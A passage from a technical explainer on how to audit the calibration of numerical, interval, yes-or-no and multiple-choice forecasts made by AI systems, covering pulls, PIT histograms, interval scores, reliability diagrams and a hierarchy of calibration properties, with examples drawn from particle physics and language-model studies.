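For forecasts of other shapes, the pull and the converted PIT value differ. Suppose a system predicts the time until the next server failure with an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero, falls off steadily, and has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Even if every forecast distribution is correct, no pull can be below −1, about 63% of the pulls are negative, and 5% exceed 2. The pulls have mean 0 and width 1, but an auditor who expected a bell curve would report a fault that doesn't exist. If the system supplies the full distribution, the auditor can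 avoid this by using $\Phi^{-1}(F(y))$ in place of the pull, as *Use Normal Predictions* suggests. For calibrated continuous forecasts of any shape, these values follow a standard normal distribution.

Normal forecasts can also be wrong when their pulls have a mean of 0 and a width of 1. If the standard deviation a system stated for each question were exactly the size of its error, every pull would be +1 or −1. If the errors fell equally often on both sides, the mean would be 0 and the width would be 1. But the PIT values would all be 0.16 or 0.84, instead of forming a flat histogram. A standard deviation describes the spread of the errors that could have occurred. If the normal forecasts were correct, many errors should be well below the stated standard deviation and a few should be more than twice as large.

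*Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) covers this case and another in which the stated uncertainty is the largest possible error. If errors are spread evenly up to that limit, the pulls are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. A language model that uses "plus or minus" for a hard limit may therefore look underconfident only because its definition is different.

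### What six questions can show

The six forecasts used earlier to illustrate PIT values have pulls of 1.3, −2.5, 0.5, 2.1, −1.2 and −0.2. These add up to zero, so they show no sign of a shift. Their squares add up to 14.08, an average of 2.35, and the square root of this average (the *root mean square*) is 1.53. Because the mean is zero, this is also the pull width. In general, the mean squared pull is the square of the mean plus the square of the width, so it combines the effects of a shift and a wrong width.

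If the forecasts are normal, calibrated and independent, the sum of $n$ squared pulls follows a *chi-square distribution* with $n$ degrees of freedom and mean $n$. Here the sum should average 6, and the probability of 14.08 or more is about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than the PIT histogram of the same outcomes, because the chi-square check also uses how far out the extreme values were.

The same distribution gives a range for the true width. If every standard deviation should have been $k$ times as large as stated, then $14.08/k^2$ follows the chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has 95% of its probability between about 1.24 and 14.45. Solving for $k$ gives an interval from about 0.99 to 3.4. This interval just includes 1, despite the probability of 0.03, because the interval is two-sided and the probability is one-sided, covering only overconfidence. The system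 probably needs wider distributions, but six questions are too few to tell whether they should be slightly wider or three times as wide.

Even these limited conclusions from six points depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that the errors are normally distributed. The pull of −2.5 contributes 6.25 of the total of 14.08, and without that question the probability for the other five would be about 0.17. If errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, a pull of −2.5 is less surprising and the evidence is weaker. The questions also have to be independent, or they count as fewer than six. The interval for $k$ also assumes that the forecasts have no overall shift and that the same factor applies to all of them.

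*Use Normal Predictions* calculates a correction from two forecasts: the Biden forecast and one that Denmark would have 15,000 COVID deaths by the start of 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The post uses an outcome of 3,200 deaths, which gives a pull of −2.36. The root mean square of the two pulls is 1.73, so the post recommends making future intervals 73% wider, though it acknowledges that an estimate from two points is very uncertain. By the chi-square calculation, the 95% interval for the true correction factor runs from 0.9 to about 11.

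The sum of squared pulls becomes more informative with larger sets. Collins and Pumplin (2001), in *Tests of goodness of fit to multiple data sets*, give the usual rule that for $N$ data points the total should be within roughly $\sqrt{2N}$ of $N$, which for 300 questions is 300 give or take 24. They also warn that a good total can hide a badly fitting subset. If ten of the 300 stated standard deviations should have been 1.8 times as large, the expected total would rise by only about 22, which is within the normal variation. Collins and Pumplin recommend testing subsets as well, and dividing the probability threshold for a single failure by the number of subsets, since any of them could fail by chance.

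### A neural network for a particle detector

ATLAS is a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. Its calorimeter absorbs particles and records their energy in nearly 200,000 cells, but some kinds of particle produce a smaller signal than others for the same energy. The ATLAS Collaboration trained a neural network to predict, for each cluster of cells, the ratio of the signal to the energy deposited, along with an uncertainty. The training and test data came from simulations, so the true ratio was known for every cluster.

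Most of the pulls followed a normal curve centred close to 0, with a width below 1. The physicists concluded that the uncertainties were unbiased and "conservative" (underconfident, in this report's terms). A second network with a different design gave uncertainties mostly within 10% of the first network's, so the uncertainties were less likely to be a quirk of one design.

This result has two limits that also matter for audits of other AI systems. The widths came from bell curves fitted to the pulls, and such curves describe the bulk better than the tails. The researchers had also removed about 3% of clusters beforehand, and close to 10% in the most crowded collisions, because none of the networks could learn them. The pull width therefore doesn't cover the cases where the network was least reliable. An auditor who discards questions on which a language model gave an unusable answer creates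 the same gap.

A good pull width also doesn't show that a system can distinguish hard cases from easy ones. The ATLAS researchers checked this separately by looking at clusters with unusually large stated uncertainties. Most were in or near thin sensors in the gap between the central and end sections of the calorimeter, where the network had little information, so high uncertainty made sense.

### The reference value can be noisy too

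In a simulation, the true answer is exact. Outside one, the auditor often has to compare a forecast with a measurement that has its own error. If the forecast describes the true value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference value $r$ has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the variances add. The correct pull is

$$z = \frac{r-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

Suppose a system estimates a city's true unemployment rate with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the auditor compares it with a survey whose sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between the estimate and the survey result has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing that difference by 0.3 would give a calibrated system a pull width of 1.67 and make it look badly overconfident.

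The auditor also has to check which quantity the question was about. If it was the published survey figure, a calibrated system would already have included the sampling error in its stated uncertainty of 0.5. Adding that error again would reduce the pull width to 0.78 and make the system look underconfident.

Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, tested this with noise of a known size. Their networks approximate scattering amplitudes, quantities that physicists use to work out how likely a given result of a particle collision is. Exact amplitudes are slow to compute but have no randomness. The researchers added normal noise to the training values, at levels from 0.25% to 10% of each amplitude. A network that learns well from such data should predict the exact amplitude and state the noise as its uncertainty. Its pulls should then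 follow a standard normal distribution when the reference is the noisy value. (With the exact value as the reference, the errors would be far smaller than the stated uncertainty, and the network would look underconfident.)

Two kinds of network passed this test at every level of added noise: a Bayesian network, which represents each weight by a distribution, and a simpler network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation. When the added noise fell below about 2%, the stated uncertainty levelled off near 0.5%, which the researchers attribute to the limited size of the network.

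They also separate two sources of uncertainty. What they call *systematic* uncertainty comes from noisy data or a limited network, and remains however much training data there is. *Statistical* uncertainty comes from having too little training data, and they estimate it from the disagreement between many sampled versions of the network. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, define a pull for each and one for the total:

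| Pull | Reference value | Uncertainty in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | Noisy training value | Systematic |
| Statistical | Exact value | Statistical |
| Total | Noisy training value | Square root of the sum of both variances |

Computing the statistical pull requires the exact value, which is known only for simulated data. Someone auditing forecasts of real events sees only the outcomes, so they can test the total uncertainty but not its parts.

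The 2024 experiments also showed that averaging can make a system underconfident. When Bahl and colleagues combined several networks, the average prediction was more accurate than the individual ones, but the systematic uncertainty that the networks had learned didn't shrink to match. The same could happen if someone averaged both the forecasts and the standard deviations of several language models. Dividing the statistical uncertainty by the square root of the number of averaged samples, as for independent measurements, produced pulls that departed from a standard normal distribution, apparently because the samples were not independent enough.

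Pulls cannot reveal an error that the forecast and the reference share. If the training and test values are all shifted by the same amount, the network learns the shift and its pulls look perfect. When exact values are unavailable, physicists can sometimes test measurements against one another. *The FIT-pull Method* (Balbi, Vagnoni and Vecchi, 2007) describes a tool of this general kind that can test the reliability of the LHCb detector's particle-track measurements on real data.

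### Two standard checks that disagree

Machine-learning researchers often check uncertainty estimates without calculating pulls, by comparing the mean squared error with the mean of the stated variances. If the forecasts are unbiased and the stated standard deviations are right, these two means should be equal and the mean squared pull should be 1, so the two checks should agree.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compared two calibration tests on nine published datasets of chemical and materials predictions, with between 2,040 and 13,885 predictions each. One test checks whether the mean squared pull is close to 1, and the other checks whether the typical error matches the typical stated uncertainty. The tests disagreed on five datasets. In one, the mean squared pull was 1.23, clear evidence of overconfidence, but the typical error was 5.5%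 smaller than the typical stated uncertainty, a gap that could be due to chance. In another, the typical error was 26% larger than the typical stated uncertainty, but the mean squared pull was an acceptable 0.97.

For example, suppose a system answers 99 questions with a stated standard deviation of 1 and one question with a stated standard deviation of 100. Its errors on the 99 are typically 2, twice the stated value, and its error on the last is 30. The mean stated variance is about 101, almost all of it from the last question, while the mean squared error is only about 13, so comparing the two suggests extreme underconfidence. The mean squared pull is 3.96, which correctly shows that the system was overconfident by a factor of about 2 on nearly every question.

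Pernot tested this explanation by removing the 5% of predictions with the largest uncertainties. The two checks then agreed notably better on three of the five disputed datasets. In the other two, the errors themselves had very heavy tails, and Pernot considered neither check reliable. The checks agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets of materials properties.

Comparing squared errors with variances works even less well in an AI audit that mixes car registrations with interest rates, because the questions with the largest numbers dominate both averages. Pulls avoid this problem because they have no units, but their mean square is still sensitive to heavy tails in their distribution. Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated datasets of 5,000 predictions and computed a 95% interval for the mean squared pull using the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data. When the pulls were normal,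 about 95% of datasets passed the check, as they should. With the heaviest tails tested, only about 65% passed. The intervals were too narrow because a sample often contains too few extreme values for the bootstrap to capture their effect on the mean.

Outliers can also make the check too lenient. One of the 33 datasets had a mean squared pull of about 820 because of five extreme errors among 5,905 predictions. The dataset still passed, since those errors widened the bootstrap interval enough to include 1.

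### Normal pulls are not the test

Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, shows why pulls should not be required to look normal, in addition to having the right mean and width, when a system states only a mean and a standard deviation. The nine datasets had pull widths between 0.92 and 1.11, but the pulls were clearly not normal in seven or eight of them. This doesn't count against these systems, because a standard deviation doesn't specify the shape of the error distribution. Heavy-tailed pulls do count against a system that explicitly states a normal distribution.

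The same data show why the mean and the width need separate checks. One dataset of 5,000 predictions passed with a mean squared pull of 0.97, but its mean pull was 0.26 away from zero, about 20 times the uncertainty in that mean. Its width was 0.95 because the stated standard deviations were slightly too large, and this offset the shift's effect on the mean squared pull.

In another dataset the width was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1, but the curve that best fitted the pulls had tails so heavy that its theoretical standard deviation was infinite. If that curve is even roughly right, the width would vary a lot from sample to sample, so getting 0.99 was partly luck.

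### Measures that resist outliers

An auditor can reduce the influence of outliers by replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a range. The ATLAS Collaboration did this for the accuracy of its energy estimates because extreme values kept changing the means as the sample grew, while the medians stayed stable. Its measure of spread is the narrowest range that contains 68% of the values. For standard normal pulls, half of this range is about 1. An even simpler measure is the median size of the pulls, ignoring their signs, which should be about 0.67. In the six-question example it is 1.25, which suggests a width of about 1.9, though so few questions give only a rough estimate.

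These targets assume a normal shape, unlike the mean of 0 and width of 1. For the exponential forecasts of server failures, the median pull would be about −0.31 even with perfect calibration. If the full distributions are available, the auditor should apply the robust measures to the converted PIT values instead.

Robust measures are also insensitive to the outliers that may matter most. In the example with the pull of −18, they would correctly show that the other 99 forecasts were fine but would not reveal that the system had overlooked a disaster. It is therefore better to report a robust width alongside the ordinary one and to count the pulls beyond ±3, which make up about 0.3% of a normal distribution.

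Pernot proposes checking for heavy tails using the gap between the mean and the median of the squared pulls, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. The scaled gap is about 0.64 for normal pulls, and Pernot would not rely on the mean squared pull when the gap is above 0.8. For datasets above that limit, one could retrain the model on its worst cases until the tails shrink, or give up formal tests and judge plots by eye. Pernot considers it most promising to have systems state intervals or full distributions. A coverage check counts a pull of 18 as one miss, the same as a pull of 2, so one outlier can't decide the result.

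### Scientists' own error bars

Heavy tails also occur outside machine learning. Collins and Pumplin cite a study by Bukhvostov of errors in particle-physics experiments, in which 65 of 933 data points (7%) were more than three standard deviations out. A normal distribution would put only two or three points there. The middle of the distribution had the expected normal shape, so the experimenters had usually judged their ordinary errors correctly.

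Collins and Pumplin attribute at least part of the excess to "bugs", their term for rare errors that nobody allowed for, such as a software fault, an unforeseen background signal or a mismeasured target. They use Bukhvostov's results to estimate that the probability of a bug is about 15% in the class of experiments studied, and note that many bugs are too small to identify. The 65 extreme points alone would contribute at least 0.63 to a mean squared pull that should total 1. An AI system with this record would look well calibrated on a robust measure and overconfident on the ordinary pull width. Widening all its distributions would be a poor remedy, because its usual error estimates were right but didn't allow for rare mistakes.

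## Checks for intervals, yes-or-no answers and multiple choice

Many systems state a 90% interval, the probability of an event, or one probability for each of four options, instead of a standard deviation or a full distribution. Each of these formats needs its own check.

### Coverage curves

If a system states intervals at several confidence levels, the auditor can plot the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals against the stated level. This *coverage curve* follows the diagonal for a calibrated system and runs below it for an overconfident one.

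A central interval at level $c$ leaves a probability of $(1-c)/2$ on each side. The outcome falls inside it when the PIT value $u$ is between $(1-c)/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, which is the same as

$$|2u-1| \le c.$$

The coverage curve is therefore the cumulative plot of $|2u-1|$, where $u$ is the PIT value. This transformation folds the PIT histogram at one half, putting its left side on top of its right. PIT values of 0.03 and 0.97 both become 0.94, so the curve does not show the direction of the error.

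Suppose two systems give normally distributed forecasts. One centres them half a standard deviation too low. The other centres them correctly, but its standard deviations should be 1.12 times as large.

| | Centred too low | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Outcomes below the 90% interval | 1.6% | 7.1% |
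| Outcomes above the 90% interval | 12.6% | 7.1% |

The two systems have practically identical coverage curves but need different corrections. Counting the misses on each side of the intervals distinguishes the systems. Over 300 questions, the system with low forecasts would have about 5 outcomes below its 90% intervals and 38 above, while the system with narrow intervals would have about 21 on each side.

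An auditor should therefore report the two counts separately. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) define an interval forecast as calibrated if outcomes fall below the interval with probability $\alpha/2$ and above it with probability $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the probability the interval is supposed to leave out (0.1 for a 90% interval). A common looser definition requires only that coverage be at least $1-\alpha$, so a system could pass with intervals that are far too wide.

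This check assumes that the interval is central, with equal probability in each tail. A language model asked for "a 90% interval" might instead give the shortest range that contains 90% of its probability, which leaves unequal tails if the quantity is skewed. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cites the view that comparing intervals is difficult and perhaps impossible when the forecaster knows the required coverage but not the required quantiles. Asking explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles is safer.

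### The interval score

Coverage doesn't penalize wide intervals. As *QuantSightBench* points out, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage. Counting the misses on each side separately doesn't fix this. A system with no information about the answers could give an infinite interval on 90% of questions, an absurdly high one on 5% and an absurdly low one on the other 5%. It would hit the 90% target exactly, with the right number of misses on each side.

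The *interval score*, or Winkler score, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>U\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. In the car example, the 90% interval ran from 8,355 to 11,645 registrations and the outcome was 11,900. The width is 3,290. The outcome missed by 255, which the factor of $2/0.1 = 20$ turns into a penalty of 5,100, for a total of 8,390. A system with a standard deviation of 1,200 instead of 1,000 would have caught the outcome and scored 3,948. The interval from zero to a million would have scored a million.

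The factor $2/\alpha$ ensures that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Raising $U$ by one unit always adds one point for width, and it reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ points whenever the outcome lies above $U$. The added width and the expected reduction are equal when the outcome has a probability of $\alpha/2$ of exceeding $U$, so the best upper end for a 90% interval is the 95% quantile. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 5% quantile.

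*FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast financial returns, uses the score on 80% intervals to penalise both "cowardice" and "recklessness". On a mixed question set, questions with large numbers would dominate the average, as with squared errors. To prevent this, *QuantSightBench* first takes logarithms of $L$, $U$ and $y$, which reduces the score in the car example from 8,390 to 0.77. The score stays proper because taking logarithms preserves quantiles, but the method fails for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as returns.

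A poor interval score can come from bad calibration or from a lack of information. Allen and colleagues split the average score into three parts:

$$\text{average score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the same interval, taken from the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the system's intervals would improve on that score if they were perfectly corrected. Miscalibration is how much worse the system's intervals score without that correction. A system that always gives an infinitely wide interval has zero discrimination and infinite miscalibration.

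### Reliability diagrams

For a yes-or-no question, the predictive distribution is a single probability. The auditor groups questions by that probability and plots how often the event happened in each group, as in the earlier check of the Chicago rain forecaster. This plot is called a *reliability diagram*. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than the system predicted. An overconfident system's probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, so its points are typically above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

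The Chicago forecaster used round numbers, so the groups were obvious. If a system answers 0.137 on one question and 0.142 on the next, the auditor has to choose bins, and that choice can completely change the reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose a method that doesn't require choosing bins.

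Their solution is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting frequencies under the constraint that the frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Here is how it works on six questions.

| Stated probability | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted frequency | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

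The algorithm starts with every question as its own group, with a frequency of 0% or 100%. It merges neighboring groups wherever the frequency falls from one to the next. The "yes" at 25% and the "no" at 40% merge into a group with a frequency of 50%. The next question, a "no" at 60%, has a frequency of 0%, so it joins them and the group's frequency becomes 33%. No falls remain, so the algorithm stops, and the groups it has formed from the data become the bins. For a leading weather model's forecasts in Niamey, the method assigned a frequency of 12.5% to all probabilities between 17% and 38%, and 48.1% to those between 40% and 81%.

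The constraint is usually reasonable, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practitioners tend to dismiss falling curves as artefacts anyway. But if a language model's 95% answers really were correct less often than its 80% answers, the method would hide this by merging the two into one flat stretch of the curve.

To show how far the curve could stray by chance, the auditor can repeatedly simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities and redraw the diagram each time. The middle 90% of the simulated curves form a *consistency band* around the diagonal. This method assumes the questions are independent.

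The fitted frequencies also give a measure of miscalibration. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It is 0.194 for the six questions and falls to 0.111 when the fitted frequencies replace the stated probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this 0.083 difference the miscalibration component. With so few questions it is mostly noise, since a perfectly calibrated system that stated these six probabilities would average a Brier score of about 0.17, only slightly below 0.194.

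### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers more often summarise a reliability diagram by its *expected calibration error* (ECE). The auditor sorts $N$ questions into bins and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|,$$

where bin $m$ contains $n_m$ questions, $\bar p_m$ is their average stated probability and $\bar y_m$ is the share of events that happened. For the same six questions, the result depends almost entirely on the number of equal-width bins:

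| Bins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.367 |

With one bin, the average probability and the overall frequency are both 50%, so all errors cancel. With ten bins, every question is alone in its bin, so each bin's frequency is 0 or 1. Larger sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Because the formula adds up absolute gaps, chance always pushes the ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated system answers 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.10. An ECE therefore means little without the number of questions and the bins.

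A low ECE, like good coverage, doesn't show that forecasts are informative. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. Only 17% of the events happened. Someone who knew this share and answered 17% every time would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.141, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The human crowd had a worse ECE (0.055) but a far better Brier score (0.061). Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities were worse than the constant 17% forecast on both measures, with an ECE of 0.104 and a Brier score of 0.146.

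### Why two outcomes are a special case

Faults on different questions can cancel out in a PIT histogram, so it helps to distinguish two properties. *Probabilistic calibration* means that PIT values are uniform over the whole set. *Auto-calibration*, a stronger property, means that the outcomes of questions with the same predictive distribution follow that distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the two properties are equivalent when there are only two possible outcomes.

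The proof uses the randomised PIT. Count "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and suppose the system states a probability $p$ for "yes". A "no" then puts the PIT value at random between 0 and $1-p$, and a "yes" puts it between $1-p$ and 1. If the event actually happens with frequency $q$ on these questions, the density of the PIT values is $(1-q)/(1-p)$ below the point $1-p$ and $q/p$ above it. The height of the step between them is

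$$\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Questions with different stated probabilities have steps at different points, so the steps cannot cancel each other out. The density is therefore flat only if every step is zero, which requires $q=p$ for every stated probability.

With three outcomes, two different forecasts can have a step in the same place. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, a system states probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% on half of the questions, when the true probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0%. On the other half it states 50%, 25% and 25%, when the true probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel across the two halves and the PIT values are uniform.

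For yes-or-no questions, therefore, stated probabilities and outcomes alone can't give a stronger result than a reliability diagram whose points lie on the diagonal. However, the equivalence holds only for exact densities. A ten-bin PIT histogram blurs the steps in the density, so the reliability diagram is the better display.

### Multiple choice

Most calibration studies of multiple-choice answers look only at the option the system rates most likely. The system has *confidence calibration* if its top options are correct 70% of the time when it gives them a 70% probability, and likewise at every other level. One reliability diagram is enough to check this, but it doesn't show how the system divides the remaining probability among the other options.

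Resin and colleagues give an example with three options. The system always assigns them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the true probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%. Its top option is right 40% of the time, as predicted, so the system passes a check of that option alone. But the second option is more likely than the first, and the third is only a third as likely as the system predicted. Anyone who used the system's probabilities to insure against the third option would overpay heavily.

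*Class-wise calibration* requires each option's probability to match how often that option is correct, and checking it takes one reliability diagram per option. It is still weaker than auto-calibration. If an option gets 30% in two equally common distributions and is right 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, its diagram will still look perfect.

Resin and colleagues suggest a less demanding combination of checks, which they say nobody has yet tried in practice. Alongside confidence calibration, the auditor checks that each option's average probability matches how often it was right overall, and that among the questions where the system favours a given option, that option is correct more often than any other. Either added check would have revealed the problem in the three-option example.

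Class-wise checks make sense when the options mean the same thing on every question, such as "rates rise", "rates stay the same" and "rates fall". In a general knowledge test, option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next, so a diagram for each letter would mainly show whether the system favours certain positions. To check the probabilities themselves, the auditor can treat every option as a separate yes-or-no statement and put them all in one reliability diagram. The four options from one question still don't count as four independent questions.

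### A distribution over a probability

Some systems give a probability, such as 60%, and also express how sure they are of it. Dai and colleagues built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and outputs a distribution over the event's probability. This distribution is a mixture of five *Beta distributions*, which are curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the first is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 compared with 0.20.

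No record of single outcomes can show which of the two was right. If $b(p)$ is the density of the stated distribution, the probability of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \int_0^1 p\,b(p)\,dp,$$

which is the mean. Both distributions predict "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, so they get the same reliability diagram and the same expected value of any score, however many events the auditor collects. The spread would matter only if several outcomes shared one unknown probability, like repeated tosses of the same bent coin. Two tosses would then both come up "yes" 36.5% of the time under Beta(30, 20) and 40% of the time under Beta(3, 2). But an election or a merger happens once.

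This also rules out a scoring rule that rewards reporting the spread honestly. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper score for such distributions. The reason they give is that the forecast is about probabilities, but the auditor observes only outcomes.

Dai and colleagues showed the effect on 30,000 artificial questions with known distributions. A network trained only on outcomes learned Beta(1.4, 0.4) when the true distribution was Beta(50, 10). Its mean was roughly right, 0.78 instead of 0.83, but its spread was far too wide. When they added simulated human forecasts drawn from the true distribution, the network learned Beta(44.8, 9.1).

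For real questions, they compare the spread with human forecasts instead. On Metaculus, they use the histogram of individual forecasters' probabilities. Polymarket has only a market price, so they use the range of prices over time. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Adding human forecasts to the training data reduced the divergence from 11.6 to 9.5 for forecasts by Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 9.0 to 8.8 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.

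This comparison tests whether the calibrator can predict human disagreement. Forecasters who read the same mistaken news report will agree closely, and a calibrator that matches them will have a narrow spread around a bad estimate. How much a market price moves over time is yet another quantity.

Dai and colleagues also found that questions with a wider spread had worse Brier scores, and they take this as evidence that the spread is a reliable signal of error. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the spread and the expected error both depend on the mean. A Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, and a calibrated forecast of $m$ has an expected Brier score of $m(1-m)$. Both are largest when $m$ is near 0.5. If $\alpha+\beta$ were the same for every question, the spread would add no information to the mean, but wide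 distributions would still go with large errors.

An auditor can still test the spread if the system ties it to something observable, such as the probability that a randomly chosen Metaculus forecaster will give. That probability is a number, so the auditor can use a PIT histogram. A flat histogram would show that the system's predictions of forecasters' answers are calibrated, even if those answers are poor forecasts of the event.

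## Why a flat histogram does not prove good calibration

Uniform PIT values guarantee auto-calibration for yes-or-no questions but not for numerical ones, where errors can cancel. A system can have a flat PIT histogram, a pull width of 1 and correct coverage at every level even though all its forecasts are wrong.

### A hierarchy of calibration

Resin and colleagues rank the meanings of "calibrated" by strength. The table lists the main ones for numerical outcomes, from strongest to weakest.

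| Property | What it demands | What an auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among questions given the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution | Many outcomes for each distribution |
| Threshold calibration | For every threshold, outcomes stay at or below it as often as stated, at each stated probability | A reliability diagram for each threshold |
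| Quantile calibration | For every level, such as 90%, outcomes stay at or below the stated quantile 90% of the time, whatever its value | A reliability diagram for each level |
| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are uniform over the whole set | One histogram |
| Marginal calibration | The average of all the predictive distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes | One plot with two curves |

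Suppose a system forecasts car registrations every month. Each forecast implies a probability that registrations will be 10,000 or fewer. Threshold calibration requires that in months when this probability is 30%, registrations are at or below 10,000 about 30% of the time, and likewise for all other probabilities and thresholds. Quantile calibration instead groups months by the value the system gives for a particular quantile. In months when its 90% quantile is 12,000, registrations should be at or below that number 90% of the time.

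Auto-calibration implies all the other properties, but for numerical outcomes Resin and colleagues call it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check". A language model that states a mean and a standard deviation may never give the same pair twice, so the auditor may have only one outcome for each distribution. Threshold and quantile calibration are easier to check because they group forecasts that share one number, even if the forecasts differ in everything else.

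Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove that threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent for continuous forecasts that cover the same range of values, subject to a technical condition. Each then implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. These relationships can fail when outcomes are whole numbers. Resin and colleagues construct an example with three possible outcomes in which the forecaster is quantile calibrated but neither probabilistically nor marginally calibrated.

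Marginal calibration alone is very weak. In the simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters, the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ varies around zero. Gneiting and colleagues describe a "sign-biased" forecaster who always uses −μ in place of μ. This forecaster predicts high values when μ is low, but the forecasts average out to the right overall distribution, so they are marginally calibrated. The fault would show up in a PIT histogram. A forecast made of ten samples from the right distribution is also marginally calibrated, but not probabilistically calibrated.

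Marginal and threshold calibration also require outcomes on a common scale. An auditor can't average a distribution for car registrations with one for rainfall. For a mixed question set, the PIT histogram is therefore often the only one of these checks that works without rescaling, which makes the miscalibration it can't detect more important.

### A flat histogram from wrong forecasts

The "unfocused" forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues knows μ but puts only half of the probability around it. The other half goes around a value one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal chances. The true distribution is $N(\mu,1)$, where $N(a,b)$ stands for a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $b$, and the forecast is

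$$\tfrac12 N(\mu,1)+\tfrac12 N(\mu+t,1), \qquad t=+1 \text{ or } -1.$$

To see that the PIT values are uniform, set μ to zero, which leaves them unchanged. With $\Phi$ again the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the two possible forecasts are

$$F_+(x)=\tfrac12[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)], \qquad F_-(x)=\tfrac12[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x+1)].$$

For any probability $p$, there is a point $x$ where $F_+(x)=p$. The other forecast has the same value at $x-1$, since $F_-(x-1)=\tfrac12[\Phi(x-1)+\Phi(x)]=p$. When $t=+1$, the PIT value is therefore at most $p$ if the outcome is at most $x$, which has probability $\Phi(x)$. When $t=-1$, it is at most $p$ if the outcome is at most $x-1$, which has probability $\Phi(x-1)$. The two signs of $t$ are equally likely, so the overall probability is $\tfrac12[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)]=p$, and the PIT values are uniform.

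| Share of PIT values | Shifted up ($t=+1$) | Shifted down ($t=-1$) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 17.4% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Lower half | 69.1% | 30.9% | 50% |
| Highest tenth | 2.6% | 17.4% | 10% |

The histogram for each sign has a clear slope, but the slopes run in opposite directions and cancel exactly. Pulls don't reveal the problem either. The forecast mean is always half a unit off, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. But the extra component also raises the stated variance to 1.25, so the pulls have mean 0 and width 1.

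The fault does show up in a marginal check. On average, the unfocused forecaster gives a probability of 2.9% to outcomes above 3, but only 1.7% of outcomes are that high. The fault also shows up when an auditor groups the questions by the centre of the forecast. When the centre is 2, the outcomes average about 1.62, because a high forecast is more likely to have been shifted up than down. Gneiting and Resin show the same kind of fault with reliability diagrams for means, quantiles and thresholds.

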